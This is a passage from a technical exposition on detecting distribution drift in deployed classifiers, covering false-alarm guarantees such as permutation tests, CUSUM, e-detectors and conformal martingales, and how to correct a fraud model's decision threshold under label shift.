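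DataEval's documentation gives no false-alarm rate for this rule, and the rate depends on the sample sizes. Its example has 200 training cases, 100 validation cases and 50 current cases. By the noise-floor formula, the average distance to drift-free current data is then about 1.3 times the baseline, because the current window is half the size of the validation set. With the example's 64 features, at least one ratio would almost certainly exceed 1.4 by chance. If the current window is much larger than the validation set, the ratio usually stays below 1 without drift, and the detector misses moderate shifts. The baseline is also a single random draw, so if the validation set resembles the training set unusually closely in one feature, every later ratio for that feature is too high.

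#### A permutation test

A permutation test measures the threshold from the two windows themselves. To compare 1,000 reference payments with 1,000 current ones, the monitor computes W1, pools the 2,000 payments, deals them at random into two new groups of 1,000, and computes W1 again. It repeats the shuffle B times, say 199. If nothing has changed, the real split is just another random split, so its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 200. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, gives the p-value as

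p = (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the monitor raises an alarm only when p is at most 0.05, meaning the real distance is among the ten largest of the 200, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds for any sample size, distribution and statistic, including the sliced and joint distances, provided the payments are exchangeable, meaning that without drift every ordering of them is equally likely. The 5% is an average over possible reference windows, so a bank that reuses an unrepresentative window every day can get false alarms far more often.

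For one feature, the shuffles take little computation because the pooled values need sorting only once. For the joint distance, every shuffle means solving the transport problem again. Tan and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training, reference and current data into small batches. They compute the distance from each training batch to one reference batch and to one current batch, then apply a paired t-test to the differences. Noise raises both distances by about the same amount, so without drift the differences average zero. Because computation grows with the cube of the sample size, splitting windows of 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 should take about 250,000 times less computation than 200 full-size distances. The false-alarm rate is then approximately 5%, provided the batches are independent and there are enough of them for the average difference to be close to normally distributed.

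#### A concentration bound

A concentration bound limits how far a sample is likely to stray from the distribution it came from. Li and Martínez use one to detect attacks on sensors. A model predicts each sensor reading, and the detector compares N stored prediction errors from normal operation with the T most recent ones. If P is the true distribution of errors without an attack, the triangle inequality gives

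W1(stored, recent) ≤ W1(stored, P) + W1(P, recent).

Fournier and Guillin's theorem limits each term on the right with high probability, and the alarm threshold is the sum of the two limits, ε_B + ε_D. For a single sensor and enough data, the first limit is

ε_B = √( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) ),

where β is the allowed probability of exceeding it, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the noise. The formula for ε_D puts T in place of N and (Δ − β)/(1 − β) in place of β, where Δ is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts. In the simulated example, N is 1,000, T is 100, β is 1% and Δ is 5%. The two limits are 0.039 and 0.119, so the threshold is 0.158. Over 10,000 steps without an attack, the detector raised an alarm at 3.68% of them.

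The theorem guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most Δ at each time step. It assumes independent errors and light tails, which payment amounts may lack unless the bank takes logarithms. It also assumes correct values for c₁ and c₂, which a bank would have to estimate. The guarantee applies to each step, not the whole run, and a 3.68% false-alarm rate over 10,000 steps would give 368 false alarms. The threshold also limits sensitivity. If an attack gives the errors a distribution within 0.039 of the stored sample, the probability of an alarm at any given step is at most about 4%.

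### What repetition does

Suppose the bank tests 14 independent features once a day, each at the 5% level. On a day without drift, the probability that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. The bank therefore gets at least one false alarm on about 51% of such days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so each feature gets 0.05/14, or 0.36%. The probability of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent, and the bank expects at most one or two false-alarm days in 30. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. If a statistic is roughly normal and a one-sided test at 5% detects a given shift 80% of the time, the same test at 0.36% detects it 42% of the time and needs about twice as much data to get back to 80%. A permutation test also needs more shuffles, at least 279. With 199,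 its smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so it could never raise an alarm at 0.36%.

Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when there are many features. It sorts the K p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 · k/K, and raises alarms for the features with the k smallest p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below 5%. The procedure helps most when a change affects many features. If seven of the 14 features drift, the seventh-smallest p-value only has to be at or below 2.5%, but a feature that drifts alone has to meet the same 0.36% limit as under Bonferroni.

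A monitor that searches for the date of a change also runs many tests, one for each candidate date. In Song's simulations, thresholds set for one fixed date gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of sequences without a change. The same thresholds gave false alarms in 30% to 51% of these sequences when applied to the largest test statistic over 73 candidate dates. Setting the threshold from the distribution of that largest statistic brought the rate back to about 5%. A permutation test sets the threshold this way if it repeats the whole search on every shuffle.

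### Average run length, detection delay and CUSUM

Correcting for 14 features does not account for repeating the test every day. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each day will raise its first one after 20 days on average. This expected time to the first false alarm is called the average run length. With 14 uncorrected features, it is about two days. An average run length of 1,000 days requires a daily false alarm rate of 0.1%, and even then the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days is about 10%.

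Raising the alarm threshold lengthens the average run length, but it also lengthens the detection delay, the time from a real change to the alarm. The classical method for balancing the two is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires the distribution before the change, p₀, and the distribution after it, p₁. Each new case x updates the sum:

S_k = max(S_{k−1}, 0) + ln( p₁(x_k) / p₀(x_k) ).

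Suppose the bank wants to detect a rise in fraud from 2% to 5% of payments, which raises the share of payments flagged from 2.58% to 4.95%. Each flagged payment adds ln(4.95/2.58), or 0.65, to the sum, and each unflagged payment subtracts 0.025. Without a change, these steps average -0.007 per payment, but the sum is never allowed below zero, so a year without a change does not slow detection. After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.009 per payment. An alarm threshold of ln(100,000), or 11.5, gives an average run length of at least 100,000 payments and a detection delay of about 1,300 payments.

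No method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that the bank knows the distributions before and after the change, but it rarely knows the distribution after. If the classifier keeps adapting, a CUSUM on its errors may also accumulate little evidence of a change.

### E-detectors

The method in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) controls the average run length without requiring known distributions. The paper applies it to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that they stay between −80 and 80 and average at most −1 before the change. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

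An e-detector works like a series of bets. At each step the monitor stakes one new unit on a change beginning at that step, and it chooses bets that no stake can win on average if nothing has changed. After τ steps it has staked τ units, so the expected total M satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for any rule that decides when to stop. This inequality defines an e-detector. If the monitor stops and raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, then 1/α ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ], so the average run length is at least 1/α. The argument needs neither independent data nor large samples. The operators still have to state something that is true before the change, such as a limit on an average.

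### Conformal test martingales

A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days is still certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Conformal test martingales limit the probability of ever raising one. With this method, the monitor reduces each case to a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and computes the share of reference scores that are no larger than it. Without drift, this rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of wealth, adds no more, and bets on whether the next rank will be above or below one half. Without drift, its wealth cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality (1939) it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long the stream runs. With α at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

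A finite reference window makes the ranks slightly wrong, and a monitor that bet on this error would raise false alarms. The conditional version reduces each bet's payoff to allow for the largest plausible error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a bet gains on average only if the mean rank is more than 0.043 from one half. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 9.75%, which is 5% from the betting plus 5% of the remaining 95% for an unrepresentative reference window.

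#### Why late drift takes longer to detect

A monitor that keeps betting also loses wealth while there is no drift. If it loses 0.1% per case, it has about 2% of its wealth left after 4,000 drift-free cases. When drift begins, it must first multiply that remainder by about 55 to return to its starting wealth. With a constant bet, the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the drift-free period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured the effect in an earlier conditional martingale that adapts its bets. When scores shifted by one standard deviation, the median delay was 24 cases if the shift came at the start and 216 if it came after 4,000 drift-free cases.

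Their own version, published in October 2026, divides the initial unit among all possible starting times. The share for time s stays in cash until s and then begins to bet, so the share that starts just after the drift has lost nothing. After 4,000 cases without drift, that share is only about 1/400,000 of a unit, so it must grow about 400,000-fold to reach one unit. After 40,000 such cases, the factor is about 6.5 million. Because winning bets multiply, the extra growth needed depends on the logarithm of this factor, which rises only from 12.9 to 15.7. Liu and colleagues prove that no detector with this kind of guarantee can avoid a logarithmic penalty.

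The method is "parameter-free" because the operator sets only the two error levels, with no bet limits, clipping levels or warm-up period to tune. When artificially corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, it detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier version. Its computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length, so a bank with 100,000 payments a day would have to bet on batches or samples.

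The bets are only on the average rank. If scores spread out symmetrically around their old median, the average rank stays at one half and the martingale does not grow, although W1 would detect the change.

### PITMonitor and changes in calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies the same betting idea to calibration with a method called PITMonitor, which must wait for labels because it needs the true outcomes. For each outcome, it computes the probability integral transform, the probability the model gave to values at or below the one that occurred. As long as calibration is stable, these values keep the same distribution. PITMonitor ranks each value among all earlier ones, bets on any pattern in the ranks, and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

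Farran tested the detector on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in all the others. The mean delay was 77 cases after an abrupt change, and 1,919 when the drift began in part of the input space and expanded. ADWIN, a widely used detector that adapts the length of its window, did better in this test, with 0.9% false alarms and a delay of 27 cases after an abrupt change. Its theoretical guarantee covers each window separately, so the 0.9% rate may rise on longer streams. Two other detectors, KSWIN and Page-Hinkley, raised false alarms in more than 97% of streams at their default settings.

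PITMonitor detects any change in calibration but cannot tell deterioration from improvement. A model whose calibration improves can trigger an alarm, while one that has always been badly calibrated in the same way triggers none. Operators therefore have to examine the values after an alarm before recalibrating. Late changes are also hard to detect because the betting rule has adapted to a long quiet period, and because values from after the change join the ranking pool and gradually make new ones look normal. The experiments used a model that predicts a number. For a yes-or-no outcome such as fraud, the values have ties, which the monitor would have to break at random.

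### Which guarantees cover a Wasserstein statistic

| Method | What it limits | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, ratio of distances | Nothing in advance | W1 and others |
| Permutation test | False-alarm rate of one comparison | Any, including W1 |
| Batched t-test | The same rate, approximately | Any distance, including W1 |
| Concentration bound | False-alarm probability at each time step | W1 |
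| CUSUM | Average run length | Likelihood ratio |
| E-detector | Average run length | Betting wealth |
| Conformal test martingale | Probability of ever raising a false alarm | Ranks of scores |
| PITMonitor | Probability of ever raising a false alarm | Ranks of outcomes, needs labels |

The guarantees proved for W1 itself cover single comparisons. A method with "Wasserstein" in its name may not monitor W1. In *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Liang and Veeravalli (2023) use the distance only to define the possible post-change distributions, which are those within a set distance of a small sample of post-change data. They choose the one closest to the pre-change distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and run an ordinary CUSUM on the likelihood ratio between the two. The method assumes that the pre-change distribution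 is known.

A team can use permutation tests to limit false alarms from W1 over the whole stream. If it tests at a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) on day t, the levels add up to 5% over an endless stream, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test becomes less sensitive every day because the level shrinks. By day 100 the level is about 0.000005, and a p-value that small requires more than 200,000 shuffles.

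The team could also cap the daily W1 at some maximum and monitor its average with an e-detector, as Shin and colleagues do with point margins. The team would need a reliable upper limit on what that average would be without drift, given the specific reference window in use.

### Dependent and seasonal streams

Many of these guarantees fail when neighboring cases resemble each other, such as ten similar payments in a row from one card. In the real data, all ten fall into the same window, but a random shuffle scatters them over both windows. The shuffled windows therefore resemble each other more than two real windows would, so the shuffled distances are too small and the threshold is too low.

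Song tried a permutation test on drift-free sequences of 120 values in which each value was half the previous one plus fresh noise. The average of such a sequence fluctuates about as much as the average of 40 independent values. The test should have raised false alarms in 5% of the sequences but raised them in 48.8%. It compared averages with a CUSUM-type statistic, but shuffling breaks up runs of similar values in the same way when the statistic is W1.

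Block resampling keeps neighbors together by shuffling whole stretches of data:

| Length of shuffled blocks | False alarms | Real shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single values) | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer pieces to rearrange. A block length of 20 leaves only six. A bank can shuffle whole cards if dependence arises within cards, or whole weeks if it arises between days, but shuffling weeks requires a long history. If the bank compares the current week with four reference weeks, there are only five ways to choose which week counts as current, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.20. Reaching 0.05 requires 19 reference weeks, and reaching the Bonferroni level for 14 features requires 279, which is more than five years.

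Rearranging blocks of data cannot correct for a season missing from the reference window, because autumn weeks in any order contain no December payments. Using an earlier December as the reference removes the predictable seasonal difference, but a single earlier December cannot show how much Decembers normally differ from one another. Daily and weekly patterns are easier to handle because the bank can compare payments at 4 a.m. on a Tuesday with those from the same hour on earlier Tuesdays, and each past week provides another drift-free distance for setting the threshold.

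Seasonal patterns can also affect the stream-wide methods. PITMonitor and the conditional martingale assume independent cases from one distribution, so a normal seasonal swing can trigger an alarm despite the guarantee. E-detectors allow dependence, but the assumed limit on the average must hold in every season. Li and Martínez's detector monitors prediction errors, which removes the part of the pattern the model can predict. A bank could similarly subtract the usual level for the hour and weekday before computing W1, and the guarantee would then depend on how much of the pattern remains.

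## When moving the decision threshold is the right correction: the mathematics

An alarm with a known false-alarm rate means that a distribution has probably changed. Whether the bank should then move its decision threshold depends on what errors cost and on whether a score of 0.10 still means a 10% chance of fraud.

### The threshold that minimizes cost

The bank's threshold of 0.10 assumed that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, lets all four outcomes carry a cost. For a payment with fraud probability p, flagging costs p·C_TP + (1 − p)·C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p·C_FN + (1 − p)·C_TN. The subscripts stand for a true positive (a flagged fraud), a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. The two costs are equal at

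p* = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP).

The threshold p* depends only on how much more each error costs than the correct decision. If correct decisions cost nothing and a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10.

Costs can also vary from payment to payment. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of x. Refusing a payment is worth $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 in annoyance if it was genuine. The threshold is (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), which is 0.155 for a $100 payment and 0.038 for a $1,000 payment.

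When fraud becomes more common, p* stays at 0.10, but the score that corresponds to a 10% chance of fraud may change.

### How label shift changes the odds

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a payment with features x is fraudulent are

odds(x) = π/(1 − π) · P(x | fraud)/P(x | genuine),

where π is the fraud rate. Under the label-shift assumption the second factor doesn't change. The odds of every payment are therefore multiplied by the same number,

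w = [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and Elkan derive equivalent formulas. According to Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, a version for logistic regression predates both papers, dating back to at least 1979, and credit-risk analysts often use the formula.

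If fraud rises from 2% to 5%, w is 2.58, and a payment that scored 0.50 now has a 72% chance of being fraudulent. To find the old score that now corresponds to p*, divide the odds of p* by w and convert back to a probability:

t = p* / (p* + (1 − p*)·w) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 2.58) = 0.041.

The bank should now flag every payment that scores above 0.041 or, equivalently, correct all the scores and keep the threshold at 0.10. If it does both, it will flag payments with as little as a 4.1% chance of fraud. Flagging a payment at 4.1% costs 0.96 units on average, while letting it through costs 0.37. The threshold for uncorrected scores rises when fraud becomes rarer, for example to 0.18 if the fraud rate falls to 1%.

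The saving depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores are roughly normal within each class after some order-preserving transformation, with means and spreads that fit the bank's figures. Lowering the threshold to 0.041 then raises recall from 80% to 85% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.5%. The cost per 100,000 payments falls from 9,950 units to about 9,180, a saving of 8%. But investigators have a third more alerts to check, because the system now flags 6.6% of payments instead of 4.95%. Most of the increase from the original 4,580 units comes from the extra fraud, which no threshold can remove.

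Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up between 10% and 90%. When that class made up 10%, correcting the outputs with the true class rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it made up between 40% and 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Estimating the new fraud rate without new labels

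The correction requires the new fraud rate, which the bank won't know for weeks. Black-box shift estimation, as Lipton and colleagues call it, infers the rate from the share of payments that the system flags. Under the label-shift assumption, recall R and the false-positive rate F keep their old values. The flag rate f is then πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

π = (f − F) / (R − F).

When the flag rate is 4.95%, the estimate is (0.0495 − 0.01)/0.79, or 5%. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true rate as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, provided that R and F differ. The method needs no labels from the current window, but it needs old ones to measure R and F, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) leaves it out of its comparison of label-free corrections.

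Estimates from small windows are noisy. With 1,000 payments and an unchanged fraud rate of 2%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points and falls between roughly 0.8% and 3.2% in 95% of windows. A bank that corrected its threshold after every window would therefore move it between about 0.06 and 0.23 even though the fraud rate had not changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only when a shift has probably occurred. The bank can test for a shift by comparing the flag rates in the two windows, because under the label-shift assumption the flag rate changes if and only if the fraud rate does.

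Saerens and colleagues estimate the new fraud rate from the scores themselves. Their method starts with the old fraud rate, corrects every score with the odds formula, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the new rate. It repeats these steps until the rate settles. When the true rate in their simulation was 10%, this method estimated 14.7% on average and the flag-rate method 18.1%. A likelihood-ratio test based on the same method detected every changed class rate in all ten repetitions and raised no false alarm when the rate was unchanged. Unlike the flag-rate method, this method depends on well-calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) instead updates the class rate after each case, also under the label-shift assumption.

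Moving the threshold can distort the next estimate of the fraud rate. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the threshold affects the estimated class rate, which then sets the threshold. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold to 0.041 and the flag rate rises to 6.6%. If the bank's software still uses the recall and false-positive rate measured at 0.10, the software estimates fraud at 7.1% and lowers the threshold again, to 0.029. The bank can prevent this by estimating the fraud rate from the share of payments that score above 0.10, whatever threshold it acts on.

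### Detecting label drift as payments arrive

The CUSUM described earlier added one amount to its sum for each flagged payment and subtracted another for each unflagged one. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use the whole score. Under the label-shift assumption, a payment with score s is more likely after the change than before it by a factor of

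λ(s) = (π_new/π_old)·s + ((1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old))·(1 − s).

For a rise in the fraud rate from 2% to 5%, λ(s) = 2.5s + 0.969(1 − s). The CUSUM adds ln λ(s) for each payment, so a score of 0.90 adds 0.85 and a score of 0.01 subtracts 0.015. Any score above the old fraud rate of 0.02 counts as evidence of a rise.

Evans and G'Sell tested the method on 5,720 children with fever in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and simulated an outbreak that raised the share with dengue to 68%. With an average run length of 500 patients, the detector needed about 26 patients to raise an alarm, compared with about 12 for a CUSUM that used the true diagnoses. Detection took longer when they replaced the scores with yes-or-no predictions. A version that averaged over rates from 60% to 80% was just as fast, so operators don't have to know the new rate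 exactly.

Detection became much slower when the label-shift assumption failed. In a simulation with the same average run length, the detector needed about 29 cases to detect a rise in the positive class from 40% to 70% of cases. It needed 70 when the features of the two classes also moved closer together, and 184 when the classes became indistinguishable. When the classes swapped sides, it needed 541, longer than the average time to a false alarm. A general-purpose detector that looked for any change in the same scores took 64, 92 and 177 cases.

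### Two ways the label-shift estimate can fail

Suppose fraud rises to 5% and the fraudsters also change tactics, so that recall falls to 50%. The system now flags 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.45% of payments. The estimator still uses a recall of 80% and returns (0.0345 − 0.01)/0.79, or 3.1%. The bank would therefore expect to miss about 620 frauds per 100,000 payments, but it misses 2,500. The bank would lower its threshold to 0.066, assuming that all fraud still looks as it used to.

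In a worse case, fraud rises to 3.2% while recall falls to 50%:

| Per 100,000 payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 3,224 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 1,612 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 980 | 968 |
| Total flagged | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 1,612 |
| Cost in units | 4,580 | 15,476 |

The flag rate doesn't change, so W1 on the flags is zero and the estimated fraud rate stays at 2%. A controller that holds the flag rate constant would leave the threshold where it is. Precision also remains at 62%, so investigators who check only flagged payments would see nothing unusual. Yet the bank misses four times as many frauds and its costs more than triple.

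W1 on the inputs might not reveal the change either. The missed frauds are 1.6% of payments, so if they differ from ordinary payments by one standard deviation in one feature, that feature's W1 is about 0.016. This is below the noise floor of 0.018 for two windows of 10,000 payments.

### Other kinds of drift need other corrections

#### Pure feature drift

If only P(X) changes, a correct probability remains correct. Tasche calls this shift benign in principle, because the classifier needs no change. The error rates can still change a lot. Suppose new student customers add 10,000 payments, each with a 5% chance of fraud and a score of 0.05. The system lets all of them through, including 500 frauds, and recall falls from 80% to 64%. But 0.10 is still the right threshold, because flagging these payments would cost 9,500 units in false flags and prevent only 4,500 units of loss.

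A label-shift correction would make matters worse here. The flag rate falls from 2.58% to 2.35%, so the estimated fraud rate is 1.7%, although the true rate has risen to 2.3%. The bank would then raise its threshold to 0.116 and miss some frauds it should have flagged.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that a perfectly calibrated model remains calibrated when only P(X) changes, as long as the new cases are of kinds that the old data included, but that its discrimination can change. Label shift has the opposite effect. He expects stable calibration when features cause the outcome, as when a doctor predicts a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, and stable discrimination when the outcome causes the features, as in diagnosis.

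Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. As the theory predicts, the change in AUC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the studies covered diagnostic models, and there were no comparable data on calibration.

#### A distortion that keeps the order

Recalibration corrects scores that are wrong but still in the right order, such as the halved scores described earlier. If the bank uses the scores only to decide what to flag, it can instead move the threshold to the score at which one payment in ten is fraudulent, here 0.05. Either way, it needs recent labels. Estimating a fraud rate of 10% to within about two percentage points takes roughly 900 labeled payments with scores near 0.05.

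Calibration often drifts this way in medicine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models' discrimination held steady while their calibration deteriorated. Both the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the predictors had changed, so a label-shift correction would have fixed only part of the problem.

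Knowing the new fraud rate isn't enough to recalibrate. Tasche shows that many adjustments give scores with the right average, and that choosing among them requires an assumption about the kind of shift. For example, multiplying every score by 2.5 instead of multiplying the odds would turn a score of 0.50 into an impossible 1.25. The wrong choice can leave scores miscalibrated. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted their intercepts. Refitting an intercept multiplies all the odds by one number, as the label-shift correction does. The likely reason it fell short is that the effects of predictors such as cholesterol vary with age, and the original patients were younger.

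#### Concept drift that damages the ranking

Moving the threshold cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, thieves test stolen cards with small grocery purchases, which make up 5% of payments. Suppose these purchases score 0.001 and 30% of them are now fraudulent. The bank should flag them all, because for every 100,000 payments, flagging them costs 3,500 units and letting them through costs 13,500. To flag them using the existing scores, it would have to lower its threshold to 0.001. If half of all payments score above that, the bank would stop more than 45,000 additional genuine payments to prevent at most about 17,000 units of loss.

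The bank has to retrain the classifier, and it can block the purchases with a separate rule until then.

| What changed | Valid correction | New labels needed for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Error costs | Recompute p* | No |
| Class frequencies only (label shift) | Multiply the odds by w, or move the threshold | No |
| Inputs only | None | No |
| Scores distorted, order intact | Recalibrate, or move the threshold | Yes |
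| Ranking damaged | Retrain | Yes |

The bank can make the first three corrections without new labels only if it already knows which row applies, and it cannot learn that from an alarm on the inputs.

### What the bank must know before it moves the threshold

To correct the threshold for label shift, the bank first needs the costs of its errors, which it can get from its accounts. It also needs old labels to check that the scores were calibrated in the reference window and to measure the old recall and false-positive rate. With those two rates, it can estimate the new fraud rate from the flag rate. The estimate must differ from the old fraud rate by more than sampling noise.

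The remaining condition is that fraud and genuine payments each look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check that uses only old labels. The bank reweights its old payments so that fraud makes up the estimated new share, then compares their features with those in the current window. A difference much larger than sampling noise means the condition has failed. A small difference is weaker evidence that it holds, because a new kind of fraud may affect too few payments to show up. In the second failure above, the estimated fraud rate is unchanged, so the check reduces to an ordinary test for feature drift.

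A direct test requires enough new labeled cases from both classes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend testing separately whether the inputs have changed within each class. A bank may find it quicker to audit payments that the system did not flag. Suppose investigators contact the cardholders for 500 randomly chosen unflagged payments. They would find about two frauds on average before the second failure and about eight after it. If the bank treats six or more frauds as a warning, it gets a false warning in about 2% of audits before the failure and detects the failure in about 83% of audits after it.

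The audit shows that recall has fallen but not why, and the cause affects whether a correction will still be right next month. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of a cancer model that is miscalibrated at a second hospital because pathologists there grade tumors differently. If that hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's grading method, the original model will soon be better than the recalibrated one, even for the patients whose data the hospital used for recalibration. Similarly, a bank that lowers its threshold during a two-week attack on its cards has to raise it again when the attack ends.

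## Controlled experiments on false alarms and missed drift

On a live stream, nobody knows exactly when the data changed, so nobody can be sure which alarms were false. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the stream themselves, so they can draw both windows from the same data and count false alarms, or change the current window by a known amount and count misses. Several such experiments from 2025 and 2026 test the fixed cut-offs, permutation tests and corrections described earlier.

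### Alarms when nothing has changed

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* simulates 30 days of monitoring with the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features such as age and occupation. Each day, a detector compares a random batch of records with a fixed reference window. The batches come from the reference data, so every alarm is false. Each setting runs with five random seeds, which gives 150 simulated days per setting.

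The experiment covers five detectors, none of which uses the Wasserstein distance: the population stability index with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the least-squares density difference (LSDD), and adversarial validation. LSDD directly estimates the gap between two distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the two windows apart and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6.

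MMD needs a similarity score k, which is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x for reference cases and y for current ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

Without drift, current cases resemble reference cases as much as reference cases resemble each other, so the result is close to zero.

The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

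| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Sampling noise explains why the stability index improves with larger batches, but not why it does so badly at 100 cases. If the reference window is much longer than the daily batch, a given feature should exceed 0.2 on about 2% of days under the chi-squared approximation. At least one of 14 features would then exceed it on about 7 days in 30, but in the experiment this happened on 29. Empty bins are a likely cause, because census features such as native country have many rare values and the index jumps when one is missing from the day's batch. The advice to use at least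 200 cases may therefore hold only for this dataset, and a bank with many rare merchant categories might need more.

The other detectors raised very few alarms. An entry of 0.2 means one alarm in 150 days, so the "persistent fluctuations" the paper describes for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and LSDD are differences of one to three alarms.

#### The Bonferroni result does not match the tables

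*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced the false alarms of these three detectors and made them less sensitive. The tables in its appendix support neither claim. The false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes, and the table of detection rates has no results for the corrected tests. The paper also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

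The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised one or two in 150 days for most batch sizes. The experiment used alibi-detect, a Python library whose Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector applies a Bonferroni correction by default, so both rows may come from corrected runs. The correction makes no sense for MMD and LSDD, which each compare all 14 features in a single test. The case for correcting per-feature alarms so far still depends on the calculation in the earlier section on alarm thresholds.

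#### Wasserstein monitors on unchanged data

Two experiments measured the false alarms of Wasserstein monitors, with opposite results. Tan and colleagues simulated windows with 100 independent Gaussian features and no drift, and tested the joint W1 at the 5% level. Their batched t-test and an ordinary permutation test each raised an alarm in 4 of 100 simulations.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* instead compared the sliced distance with a fixed cut-off of 0.05. In 60 comparisons of unchanged image data, half on handwritten digits and half on photographs, the monitor's false alarm rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the sample size. The rate was not compatible with 5% at any sample size, whereas the rate for an MMD monitor with a permutation test was compatible with 5% at every size. A fixed cut-off cannot suit every sample size, because the noise floor falls as the windows grow.

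### Which changes each distance misses

Tan and colleagues also measured how often tests miss real changes. They changed all 100 features slightly and ran each test on windows of 5,000 cases. The batched tests split each window into 50 batches of 100. Besides W1 and MMD, they tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they estimated from the distances between neighboring cases. The table shows the share of simulations in which each test missed the change.

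| Change in all features | W1 | MMD | Kullback-Leibler | Kolmogorov-Smirnov per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.04 standard deviations | 97% | 17% | 93% | 0% |
| Variances rise by 5% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 88% |
| Every pair of features gains a correlation of 0.07 | 95% | 37% | 0% | 95% |

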